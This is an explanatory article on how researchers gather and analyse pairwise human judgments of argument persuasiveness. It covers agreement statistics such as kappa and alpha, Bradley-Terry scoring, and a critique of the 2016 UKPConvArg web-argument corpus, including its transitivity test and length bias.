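# Human pairwise judgments of model-written arguments: reasons, agreement and limits as a measure of quality

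## What annotators are asked and how their agreement is calculated

Pairwise judgment measures how good a text is by comparing it with others. A researcher shows a person two texts, asks which is better, and repeats this with other pairs and other people until there are enough choices to rank the texts. Researchers first used the method on arguments by human writers, and now often use it to test persuasive text from language models, the systems behind chatbots. The task is easy to explain and needs no training, but it is harder to know what the choices measure. The argument most people pick may be clearer or better reasoned than the other, but it may also be false or fail to change anyone's mind.

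Annotators are people whom researchers recruit to judge texts, mostly through crowdsourcing websites. In one example, they chose between two short arguments for banning the sale of violent video games to minors. One is that children copy the media they consume, so the games will make them more violent. The other is that these games are less fun and more harmful, and that people play them in groups, which shuts out "softer souls". Every annotator who saw this pair picked the argument about copying. The example comes from *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, for which Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected judgments on 14,000 pairs at IBM Research. Most pairs are less obvious, and the way a researcher sets up the task then has a large effect on the answers.

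### Setting up the task

Both video game arguments support the ban. Toledo and colleagues only paired arguments on the same side, so that an annotator's own opinion of the ban would affect both equally. If the arguments took opposite sides, a supporter of the ban might pick the pro-ban text just because they agree with it, and the researcher could not distinguish that from a judgment of quality. Researchers who want to know which side of a debate argued better still have to compare opposing arguments, preferably after asking the annotators for their own opinions on the topic.

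The wording of the question matters just as much. Toledo and colleagues asked annotators which argument most people would prefer. Annotators therefore had to predict other people's preferences, and one who preferred the "softer souls" argument could still reasonably choose the other one. The question "which do you find more persuasive?" instead measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive annotators say an argument is. Neither question measures whether anyone's view changed.

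A single overall question also leaves each annotator to decide what "better" means. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to the IBM question and has annotators judge three criteria separately: logical quality (the structure and composition of the argument), rhetorical quality (its persuasive effect and style) and dialectical quality (what it contributes to the discussion). Even the rhetorical question alone requires annotators to weigh several things against each other. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a finer scheme from earlier theory, in which the rhetorical criterion includes clarity, credibility, emotional appeal, tone and arrangement. Using separate criteria also requires more judgments. Gienapp and colleagues needed 41,859 to cover 1,271 arguments.

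A forced choice makes annotators who see no difference guess, which lowers agreement. A tie option lets them say they see no difference, but it also gives bored annotators a way to finish quickly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgments, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Ties matter most on questions such as clarity, where two competent texts can easily be equal.

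Researchers also randomize which text comes first. In the same aesthetic study, the share of choices that went to option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators. A share of 70% could mean that the annotator favours whichever item comes first, or that the better items happened to be in that position. With enough pairs, randomizing the order rules out the second explanation.

Some crowdsourced annotators click without reading, so most studies include attention checks. In the IBM study, at least a fifth of each person's judgments were hidden test questions with a known answer. Toledo and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who failed 30% of these or who agreed too little with the other annotators, which left an average of 15.9 valid answers per pair. For a question of taste, the "known answer" can only be what nearly everyone else chose, and in the later rounds the test pairs were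 ones where at least 90% of annotators had agreed. The checks therefore remove careful people with unusual taste as well as careless people, and both removals raise agreement.

A researcher can also require a reason, in free text or from a list. This slows the annotator down and costs more, but it lets the researcher check the choice against the reason. It can also change the choice. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, mention a quality-control scheme in which annotators had to justify their answers or reconsider them after seeing counter-arguments. An answer that an annotator keeps after such a challenge is probably more considered, but it is also further from an ordinary reader's quick reaction.

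### Why researchers compare instead of scoring

Asking annotators to score one argument at a time, instead of comparing two, works badly. Gienapp and colleagues review earlier attempts, including one in which three experts graded arguments from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the aspect, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. One cause is that people use scales differently. Suppose a strict annotator calls an argument good only if it deserves at least 7 out of 10, while a lenient one requires only a 4. Both privately rate the same two arguments 6 and 5. When asked about each argument separately, they disagree completely, because the strict annotator calls both bad and the lenient one calls both good. They would agree if asked which argument is better, since both rated the same one higher.

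Narimanzadeh and colleagues built a formal model of this. Each annotator weighs the features of a text in a personal way to arrive at a perceived strength. The annotator labels a single text by comparing its strength with a personal threshold, but compares two texts by judging which is stronger, so the threshold has no effect. Narimanzadeh and colleagues then simulated 100 annotators and 512 items with known true values. One procedure gave each item three yes/no votes and took the majority. The other drew random pairs of items and used the choices to rate them with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was a surprise.

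Comparison did better relative to voting as the thresholds varied more. When annotators differed in what they perceived, the two procedures performed equally well with the same number of tasks, and comparison did better only with more tasks. The same was true when some annotators answered at random. An "equal" option improved the ranking when annotators used it in moderation, but worsened it when they used it for large differences. In another test, half the items had an irrelevant feature that annotators tended to hold against them, such as a profile picture that reveals the writer's race. This prejudice affected the results of both procedures, but it affected comparison less.

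This is decent evidence about a mechanism and rather weak evidence about people. The program gives a threshold to annotators who label and none to annotators who compare, so part of the result is there from the start. Voting yes or no is also an easy opponent, since a graded scale would keep more information. The paper does include an experiment with human annotators, who compared 41 Twitter conversations about climate change for how much the participants disagreed. It tested only how many comparisons a ranking needs. (The answer is good news for budgets: the number grows a little faster than the number of items, and far more slowly than the number of possible pairs.)

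The IBM study had human annotators judge arguments from the same collection both singly and in pairs. Agreement above chance was 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. When the researchers collected a second set of answers for a sample of pairs some months later, the two sets correlated at 0.81. For single arguments, they split the existing answers into two halves, which correlated at 0.53. Some of the advantage for pairs comes from easier comparisons and larger groups of annotators. Toledo and colleagues wanted pairs with a likely winner, so they picked pairs whose single scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then drew the repeat sample from pairs on which at least 70% of annotators had agreed the first time. Each half of the single-argument answers also came from fewer people.

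*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found a smaller difference in the same direction. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. The scoring data also show the problem of personal scales in real people. One annotator gave the lowest or highest possible score in 10% of cases, and another in 81%.

When two arguments differ widely in quality, scoring them individually and comparing them directly usually give the same winner. Toledo and colleagues found that the argument with the higher individual score also won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs whose scores differed by more than half the scale. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) also reports that agreement rose with the score gap. Under one of its scoring methods, the scores and direct comparisons agreed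 on every pair with a gap above 0.75.

Pairwise comparisons show which argument annotators prefer, but not how good either one is. If two arguments both rest on an invented statistic, one will still win, and the data will look the same as data from two excellent arguments. Similarly, a language model that beats another in 70% of pairs may write well, or it may write badly and the other model even worse. Adding a tie option doesn't solve this, because annotators would give the same answer for two equally good arguments as for two equally bad ones. These cases can be distinguished only by asking annotators about each text on its own.

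Comparing every pair also gets expensive, because n arguments form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 496 for 32 arguments and almost half a million for a thousand. Gienapp and colleagues tested whether fewer judgments would do, using an existing collection of 16,000 web-argument pairs with five judgments on each. For each of twenty topics with 32 arguments, they ranked the arguments using all 2,480 judgments, then again using only a fraction of them. The results favor spending money on new pairs rather than on repeat judgments. With 368 judgments, the new ranking correlated with the full one at 0.92 when each judgment was on a different pair, and at 0.86 when there were four on each of 92 pairs.

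They followed their own advice and collected one judgment per pair for their corpus, so nobody can calculate how much its annotators agree. Ocampo and colleagues later had twelve open-weight language models judge the same pairs, and the best model reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.493 with the human answers. Without a second human's judgments for comparison, it is unclear whether that score is poor or nearly as good as possible.

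### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. If they judge ten pairs of arguments and agree on eight, it is 0.80. With more than two annotators, the standard approach is to calculate the share of all possible pairs of annotators who agree. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split four to one, six of those pairs agree, so raw agreement on that item is 0.60. A split of three to two gives 0.40. Reading "80% of annotators chose A" as 80% agreement therefore overstates agreement.

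The problem with raw agreement is that people can agree by chance. Two annotators who answer at random will agree on half of all forced choices between two arguments, or a third if they can also choose a tie. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), the standard survey of the subject, adds that chance agreement also depends on how common each answer is. If 95% of items belong in one of two categories, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

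Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out the luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and the numerator is the improvement the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

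Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were pooled and paired at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with two observers and ten yes/no items. The observers agree on six items, but alpha is only 0.095.

Now take the two annotators who agree on eight pairs out of ten. The result depends on how often they choose A.

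| | Each chooses A five times | Each chooses A nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Both choose B | 4 pairs | 0 pairs |
| They differ | 2 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

In the left column, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For alpha, the two annotators' answers are pooled, giving ten As and ten Bs. Two answers drawn from this pool differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.526, while the annotators differed in 0.2 of the cases, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.526 = 0.62. In the right column, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is higher than the observed agreement of 0.80, so kappa is −0.02 / 0.18 = −0.11. The pool now has eighteen As and two Bs, so expected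 disagreement falls to 0.189 and alpha is −0.06. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa in both columns because it corrects for small samples, and this correction shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

The value is negative even though the two annotators agree on 80% of cases, a seemingly absurd result that statisticians call the kappa paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend it because, when one answer dominates, anyone can agree on it without looking at the pairs, so the real test is whether annotators recognise the same exceptions. In the right column, each annotator judged B better in one pair, but they chose different pairs, so there is no sign that they can recognise an exception. But two exceptions are very little evidence, and one changed judgment would move the value a long way.

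*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well automated systems extract the reasoning from legal decisions, contains an example of the paradox. Scores for the form of the summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. For a count in the same study, where the values were well spread out, linearly weighted kappa was 0.91. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because the answer to some of its questions is nearly always "no". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points to another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when the answers are lopsided.

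Pairwise studies have a version of this problem, because "A" can mean either the model's text or the left-hand text. Suppose each pair has one model-written and one human-written argument, and the researcher records whether the annotator chose the model's text. Two annotators who each prefer it in nine of ten pairs, and who differ on two pairs, land in the right column with a kappa of −0.11. If the researcher instead records whether they chose the left-hand text, and shuffling put the winner on the left in half of the eight agreed pairs, the same judgments can land in the left column with a kappa of 0.60. The higher figure reflects how often the annotators pick the same text, which they may do simply because both like the model's prose, while the lower one reflects whether they find the model's text worse in the same pairs. Kappas from two studies are comparable only if both recorded the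 answers in the same way.

When the two arguments appear in random order and answers are recorded by position, chance agreement in a forced choice is close to one half. Kappa is then roughly twice the raw agreement minus one, so raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of about 0.50, and 60% gives about 0.20. Readers can use this formula to estimate kappa for studies that report only percentages.

Kappa and alpha are usually close, but specialists disagree about which is right. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa takes each annotator's habits as given, and so doesn't fully count the disagreement those habits cause. In the ten-pair example, if both disagreements go the same way, so that one annotator chooses A six times and the other four, kappa rises from 0.600 to 0.615, while alpha doesn't change. Artstein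 and Poesio find this less strange than it sounds, because agreement between annotators with opposite tendencies is worth more than agreement between annotators with the same tendency. They still recommend alpha or its relatives for the ordinary purpose of finding out whether other people would give the same answers.

Alpha also has practical advantages. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, which are common in crowdsourcing. It can also weight disagreements by how serious they are. For example, a researcher can give a disagreement between A and a tie half the weight of one between A and B. The choice of weights can change alpha considerably. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76 when small differences counted less than large ones and 0.48 when every disagreement counted the same. Anyone who reports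 alpha therefore needs to state the weights used.

That example also includes a margin of error, which many studies leave out. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the judgments 10,000 times and put the true alpha between 0.71 and 0.81 with 95% confidence. James says studies should report such intervals routinely, and cites a review of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, which found that many reports of kappa-type figures did not account for lopsided answers or sample size.

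Researchers usually treat an alpha of 0.8 as good and one from 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, by Reidsma and Carletta, traced this rule to one comment in a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. He had observed that in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles), correlations between two variables tended to be insignificant when their reliability was below 0.8. His comment concerned one use of such data in one field, but in 1996 Carletta carried the figures over to computational linguistics, where they became a standard. Krippendorff had hedged the 0.67 limit heavily, and by 2004 he thought even 0.8 rather low. Medical researchers often use a table by Landis and Koch that rates anything above 0.4 as at least "moderate". The IBM kappa of 0.42 is therefore too low by the first convention but moderate by the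 second, and the paper reporting it called it relatively high for such a subjective task.

Reidsma and Carletta also showed why no single cut-off can work. They simulated annotators who made mistakes and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. Random mistakes did little damage even at low kappa, since the classifier found no pattern in them. When the annotators overused one label, the classifier learned to do the same and scored well on test data with the same bias. If the underlying relationship was weak, this happened even when kappa was above 0.8. They advised looking at the form of the disagreement before arguing about its size. For judgments of arguments, that means checking whether people differ at random or whether, say, one group consistently prefers statistics and another prefers personal stories.

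### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet a ranking, and counting wins is unfair to an argument that happened to meet strong opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving each argument a strength, γ, and assuming that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, s = ln γ, because the formula turns into a simple difference:

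ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of a win. If one argument beats another 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so their scores differ by about 1.1. Two arguments that are equally likely to win have the same score. Only the differences between scores have meaning, because adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The scores also don't show how good an argument is in absolute terms, so the top score only identifies the best argument in the set.

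The model needs an extension to handle ties. In the version that Gienapp and colleagues use, annotators declare a tie when the gap they perceive between two arguments is below a threshold, which the model estimates from the data. If two equal arguments tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins 40%. Ocampo and colleagues more simply enter every tie as two results, one win for each argument. This correctly pulls the two scores together, but a tie then counts twice as much as a clear decision.

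If an argument never loses, its best-fitting strength is infinite. Gienapp and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding an imaginary opponent that wins once and loses once against every argument. This also draws the scores slightly towards the middle.

The model assumes that a single score can represent an argument's quality, so preferences must be transitive. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The scores also determine how often A should win. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gaps between their scores add up to 2.2, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C in 90% of comparisons. But people's preferences can be circular, and no single set of scores can reproduce that pattern. For example, A might beat B on evidence, B might beat C on style, and C might beat A on relevance.

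Toledo and colleagues checked for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Among 892 sets of three arguments with all three comparisons available, 96.2% had no circle. Random choices would have given 75%, because two of the eight possible outcomes form a circle. But these were again pairs with a gap between their single scores, where a consistent order is easiest to find. The test also used only the majority's choice in each pair, so it doesn't show whether A beats C by as much as the model predicts.

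The basic model also does not account for differences between annotators. A 75% win rate can arise because every annotator leans towards A but sometimes picks B, or because three quarters always prefer A and one quarter always prefer B. Both cases give a score gap of 1.1. In the second case, the score describes a preference that no individual holds, and only the agreement figures, or the same people's answers across many pairs, would reveal the division.

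### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether other annotators with the same instructions would give the same answers. Validity is whether those answers measure what the researcher wants to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, since annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right. They warn that it does not guarantee validity, because annotators who share a prejudice can agree on something false.

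If every annotator picked the longer argument, kappa and alpha would be perfect and the Bradley-Terry ranking would be free of cycles, but the judgments would measure only length. Toledo and colleagues guarded against this by pairing only arguments whose lengths differed by no more than 20%. Length is easy to count, but a confident tone or a false statistic that sounds plausible is harder to hold constant. Recruiting more annotators does not help, because averaging does not weaken a preference they all share. In the simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, the prejudice built into the annotators survived under both procedures.

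Low agreement can mean that annotators are making mistakes or that the arguments affect them differently. When annotators are asked which argument contains a factual error, there is a right answer, so an even split means their judgments are unreliable. But when they are asked which argument they find more persuasive, two people can disagree and both report accurately. An alpha of 0.2 would be a bad result for the first question but might correctly describe the public for the second. To distinguish mistakes from real differences in response, a researcher needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a fact-check of the claims, an expert's analysis of the logic, or a measurement of what readers believed before and after reading the arguments.

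## The 2016 web-argument study: 16,000 pairs and a test of consistency

The first large study of pairwise judgments of arguments had no such outside evidence. In *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), the computer scientists Habernal and Gurevych asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare almost 17,000 pairs of short arguments, and they treated most disagreement among the workers as error. People, not language models, wrote the arguments as posts on two debate websites, CreateDebate and ProCon. Many later researchers tested their own programs on the resulting corpus, UKPConvArg1, and Gong, Wang and colleagues still use it in *Persuasion Index* (2026).

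### Collecting the judgments

Habernal and Gurevych looked for debates with at least 25 posts of 10 to 110 words that answered the debate question directly, and threw out silly ones such as Superman against Batman. This left 16 debates, on subjects from gay marriage and spanking to Firefox against Internet Explorer. They treated each side of a debate as a separate topic, for 32 topics in all. From each topic they drew 25 to 35 arguments at random and formed every possible pair, which gave 16,927 pairs in total. Both arguments in a pair therefore support the same conclusion.

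Five workers judged each pair. They could choose either argument or call the two equally convincing, and they had to write a reason of 30 to 140 characters. About 3,900 workers took part, each judging roughly 22 pairs on average. The study cost $5,520, including pilot studies and bonuses, or about 6.5 cents per judgment.

Under the instructions, workers had to be objective, set aside their own position and not judge the truth of the proposition. In one pair of arguments for compulsory physical education, the first blames a lack of exercise for 112,000 deaths "in the year 2011 so far". The second is that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything else. Four of the five workers chose the first argument, one of them because it used statistics. The fifth called the two equal because neither cited evidence. Workers did not have to check the number. "The proposition" probably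 meant the claim under debate, but a worker could easily have thought it covered the death toll too. The corpus therefore records perceived persuasiveness and deliberately excludes accuracy.

### Estimating the right answer

Habernal and Gurevych accepted only workers from the United States with an approval rate of at least 96% on earlier jobs. They also read the reasons and rejected 1,161 answers from people who repeatedly pasted the same reason, only rephrased the arguments, argued for their own views or wrote nonsense. The rejected answers made up little more than 1% of the total, and the five people judging each pair still often disagreed.

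To get one answer per pair, they used a program called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built it to deal with spammers, workers who click anything to collect the fee. It assumes that every item has one correct answer. A worker either tries, and then gives that answer, or doesn't try, and then answers out of habit, for example by always clicking the first option. Let θ be the probability that a worker tries, and ξₐ the probability that the same worker picks answer a when not trying. Then

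P(worker gives the correct answer t) = θ + (1 − θ) ξₜ

P(worker gives a wrong answer a) = (1 − θ) ξₐ

Nobody knows θ or the correct answers at the start. The program begins with random guesses about the workers. It uses those guesses to find the most probable answers, uses the answers to improve its estimates of the workers, and repeats these two steps.

Suppose two workers with θ = 0.9 choose argument A and three with θ = 0.2 choose argument B, and that anyone who isn't trying picks each of the three options equally often. Each vote for A is 28 times as probable if A is correct as if B is, while each vote for B is only 1.75 times as probable if B is correct as if A is. Together, the votes favor A by 28² to 1.75³, or about 146 to 1, even though B has the majority.

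Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the right answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MACE's answers matched the experts' in 93% to 99% of cases, compared with 90% to 99% for a simple majority vote. In MACE's best version, θ, its estimate of workers' reliability, correlated at about 0.9 with their actual accuracy on all three tasks.

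But two arguments about spanking have no expert answer to recover. Hovy and colleagues admit that their central assumption, that anyone who tries will be right, is unrealistic even for their own tasks. The assumption does more harm when workers judge convincingness, because MACE treats a careful worker who prefers personal stories to statistics like someone who isn't trying. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a study of spam filters including MACE, concludes that such filtering distorts the distribution of answers.

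### No kappa, no alpha, and a figure of 0.935

Habernal and Gurevych did not report kappa or alpha because specialists had recently disputed their use for crowdsourcing. They cite *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, in which Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) call standard agreement measures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality corpus. Hovy and colleagues add that anyone can raise an agreement score by removing the workers who agree least, with no natural point at which to stop.

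These are good reasons not to treat alpha as proof of quality, but weaker reasons to leave it out. Alpha can be calculated even when thousands of workers each judge only a few pairs. Passonneau and Carpenter's example was also about labelling word meanings, where a single right answer is far easier to defend.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the missing figure for raw agreement between workers. MACE's confidence filter removed the least certain 5% of pairs and left 16,081. These come with 56,446 reasons from workers whose choice matched the estimated answer, which is about 70% of all votes at five votes per pair. Raw agreement between two workers was therefore probably between 0.45 and 0.6, above the 0.36 or so expected by chance but far from consensus.

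The paper does report a figure of 0.935 from its pilot study. For each pair, Habernal and Gurevych took the worker whom MACE ranked highest among those who had judged it, and compared that worker's answer with MACE's. The two matched 93.5% of the time. This does not measure agreement between workers, and because the chosen worker's vote had helped produce MACE's answer, the figure could be high even if two good workers often disagreed. The paper nevertheless uses it as the human ceiling for its computer programs, which picked the winner in 76% to 78% of pairs.

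Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues later avoided this circularity in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). They collected 18 answers per item, split the workers into two groups of nine, ran MACE on each group separately and compared the results. With five workers drawn from each group, Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for which side a comment took. Identifying a comment's side is usually easier than judging which of two comments is more convincing, so the same test on the 2016 pairs would probably have given a lower kappa.

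### The transitivity test

A ranking makes sense only if preferences are transitive. Habernal and Gurevych had judgments on every pair of arguments in a topic, so they could test this thoroughly for each topic.

1. Draw each argument as a point, or node. Each judgment becomes an arrow from the more convincing argument to the less convincing one.
2. Give each arrow a weight that reflects how firmly the workers supported it.
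3. Add the arrows to the diagram one at a time, starting with the highest weight.
4. If a new arrow would create a cycle, so that someone could follow the arrows from an argument back to itself, drop it and go on to the next.

The weight is

w = σ(sum of c for votes that match the estimated answer − 10 × sum of c for all other votes)

where c is a worker's competence according to MACE and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 10 makes dissent very expensive. If all five workers have a competence of 0.8, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.98 and a pair that splits four to one gets 0.008. In practice the most confident pairs are the unanimous ones.

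For comparison, Habernal and Gurevych also added the arrows in random order and with the least confident first. They ran everything twice, once without the pairs that MACE had labelled as ties and once with them, merging two tied arguments into a single node. The table gives the average number of pairs per topic that the program dropped because of cycles.

| Order in which pairs enter | Ties excluded (about 400 pairs) | Ties included (about 500 pairs) |
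|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 35 | 132 |
| Random | 42 | 162 |
| Least confident first | 60 | 208 |

With ties excluded and the best pairs added first, the program could add an average of 199 arrows before a cycle appeared. Habernal and Gurevych conclude that, without ties, convincingness behaves like a strict total order, in which arguments rank from best to worst and no two share a place.

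Including ties removed most of the order. The program merged so many arguments that the 33 in an average topic ended up as 16 nodes. Habernal and Gurevych infer that people find it easier to judge consistently that one argument is better than that two are equal. That may be true, but the test also penalizes ties much more heavily. Readers often answer "equal" when they can't see a difference, and small differences add up. A reader may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still see one between A and C. Merging the tied arguments turns these reasonable answers into a contradiction. A single mistaken tie also combines two arguments into one node with all the arrows of both.

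### How much of the order came from the cleaning

Habernal and Gurevych used the same procedure to produce a cleaned corpus, UKPConvArgStrict. Of the original 16,927 pairs, MACE's filter removed 846, the exclusion of ties removed 3,289, and the cycle test removed 1,142. Together, these steps removed 31% of the pairs and left 11,650. The strict corpus has no cycles because the program deleted every pair that would have created one, so its perfect consistency doesn't show how consistent the workers were.

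The paper also gives a "transitivity score", which has the same problem. If an arrow leads directly from argument A to argument Z, the score is the number of steps in the longest chain of arrows from A to Z. A high score is supposed to show that long chains of judgments agree with direct comparisons. The average was 10.8, but the program calculated it after dropping the cycles. A complete diagram of 33 arguments without cycles has an average score of exactly 12, whatever the judgments were. Adding the worst pairs first gave a slightly higher score, 11.3, although it meant dropping the most pairs.

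The main evidence of the workers' consistency is that the program had to drop 1,142 of the 12,792 pairs with a winner, or about 9%, because they contradicted the order. This slightly overstates their consistency, since a pair added early has nothing to contradict. All of the drops came from roughly the less confident half of the pairs, where about one in six failed. That is still much better than guessing, which would have contradicted the order in about half of the cases where earlier pairs had already settled it.

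The test shows that the combined judgments of five people mostly fit a single ranking, with a noticeable minority of exceptions, but it doesn't show why the exceptions occur. More pairs failed when the doubtful ones were added first, which suggests that contested judgments cause many of the cycles. But workers may disagree about a pair because some were careless or because they value different things, and both produce the same low weight. Habernal and Gurevych call the strict order a working hypothesis, and they also published a ranking of 1,052 arguments that keeps the ties. *UKP Convincing Arguments v1* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) contains the 16,081 pairs as well as the strict corpus, so anyone can repeat the test without the deletions.

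Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, treat the cleaned data as free of noise, but they also trained programs on uncleaned data, with a single worker's answer per pair, and tested them against the cleaned answers. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70% for a standard classifier, but only from 79% to 77% for their own method, which gives each argument a hidden score and allows for judgments that contradict it. A good statistical model can therefore recover most of the cleaned answers from raw votes. Because the test used the cleaned answers, it doesn't show how well the programs would predict a new reader's choice.

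*Are You Convinced?*, a later study by Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues at IBM (2019), gives better evidence for transitivity. Ten annotators judged each of more than 8,000 pairs of evidence sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers dropped the work of unreliable annotators and pairs in which neither sentence got at least 60% of the votes, but they never removed a pair for creating a cycle. Among 1,899 sets of three sentences with all three comparisons available, 99% were transitive, compared with the 75% expected from random choices. This filter also favours pairs with a clear winner, so the result applies to pairs of that kind.

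### Annotators' own opinions

Habernal and Gurevych paired only arguments on the same side because some of their topics touch on faith and sexuality, where people find it hard to put their beliefs aside. Toledo and colleagues later also paired arguments this way. Habernal and Gurevych also let workers state their own view of the topic, and 66% had no standpoint, 20% agreed with the side they were reading and 14% opposed it. Habernal and Gurevych took this as a sign that there should be no systematic bias.

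Pairing arguments for the same conclusion is a better defence against bias than having similar numbers of supporters and opponents, but the two arguments can still appeal to different people. A Christian who reads two arguments for atheism may prefer the polite one, while an atheist may prefer the one that mocks the Bible. The near balance of supporters and opponents doesn't rule this out. A researcher would have to compare how the two groups judged the same pairs, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

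There are reasons to expect a difference. Lukin and colleagues, cited by Simpson and Gurevych, found that readers' earlier stance and personality affect how persuasive they find an argument. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared excerpts from debates involving people and language models. They compared only speakers on the same political side, but still name prior beliefs as one source of disagreement among their annotators.

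However, including pairs of arguments from opposite sides may do less harm than one would expect. Gleize and colleagues used 2,622 such pairs and 3,075 from the same side. If people had mostly voted for their own side in the mixed pairs, a program given only the text should have predicted those choices less accurately. Depending on the training data, its accuracy was 69% to 71% on opposite-side pairs and 72% on same-side pairs. With 385 pairs in each test set, chance could create or hide a difference of a few points. The sentences also came from Wikipedia, whose neutral tone gives partisans less to react to than a debate website does.

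### Length

The workers may simply have picked the longer text. One argument in a pair could be up to eleven times as long as the other. In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) tested a rule that always picks the longer argument in the strict corpus, and it was right 77.3% of the time. The better of the two programs in the original paper, which used tens of thousands of linguistic features, was right 78.1% of the time. The rule's accuracy and the program's accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 across topics, so Potash and colleagues conclude that the program had mostly learned to use length.

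Gleize and colleagues repeated the check and found that the length rule was right in 77% of cases. They then built their own corpus so that length would be of little use, limiting the longer sentence in each pair to at most 30% more than the length of the shorter. In this corpus, picking the longer sentence was right in only 53% of cases, about the same as always picking the first.

Annotators still had preferences when length could not guide them, so length cannot be all that people respond to. In a pilot, the crowd and a group of in-house experts chose the same sentence in 84% of the pairs where both groups had a clear favourite. A program trained on the new pairs predicted the choice 73% of the time. Agreement between individuals was modest, with an average kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.38 for the experts.

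The fall from 77% to 53% doesn't measure how much readers like length, because a rule based on length will do badly whenever lengths are nearly equal, even if readers strongly prefer long texts. Gleize and colleagues also replaced web posts of very uneven quality with edited prose, and a mixture of bare claims and supporting evidence with evidence alone.

It is also unclear whether a preference for length is a bias. A longer post usually has room for more facts and examples, and workers often gave extra information as their reason for choosing it. But psychologists also describe a "length-is-strength" shortcut, which Gong and colleagues build into their index. Readers with little at stake take the number of reasons as a sign of quality. This description fits workers who judge 22 pairs on topics like school uniforms and web browsers for a few cents each rather well. Both explanations predict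 that the longer argument wins, so the 2016 data cannot separate them. To separate them, a researcher could pad an argument with empty sentences and see whether people start to prefer it.

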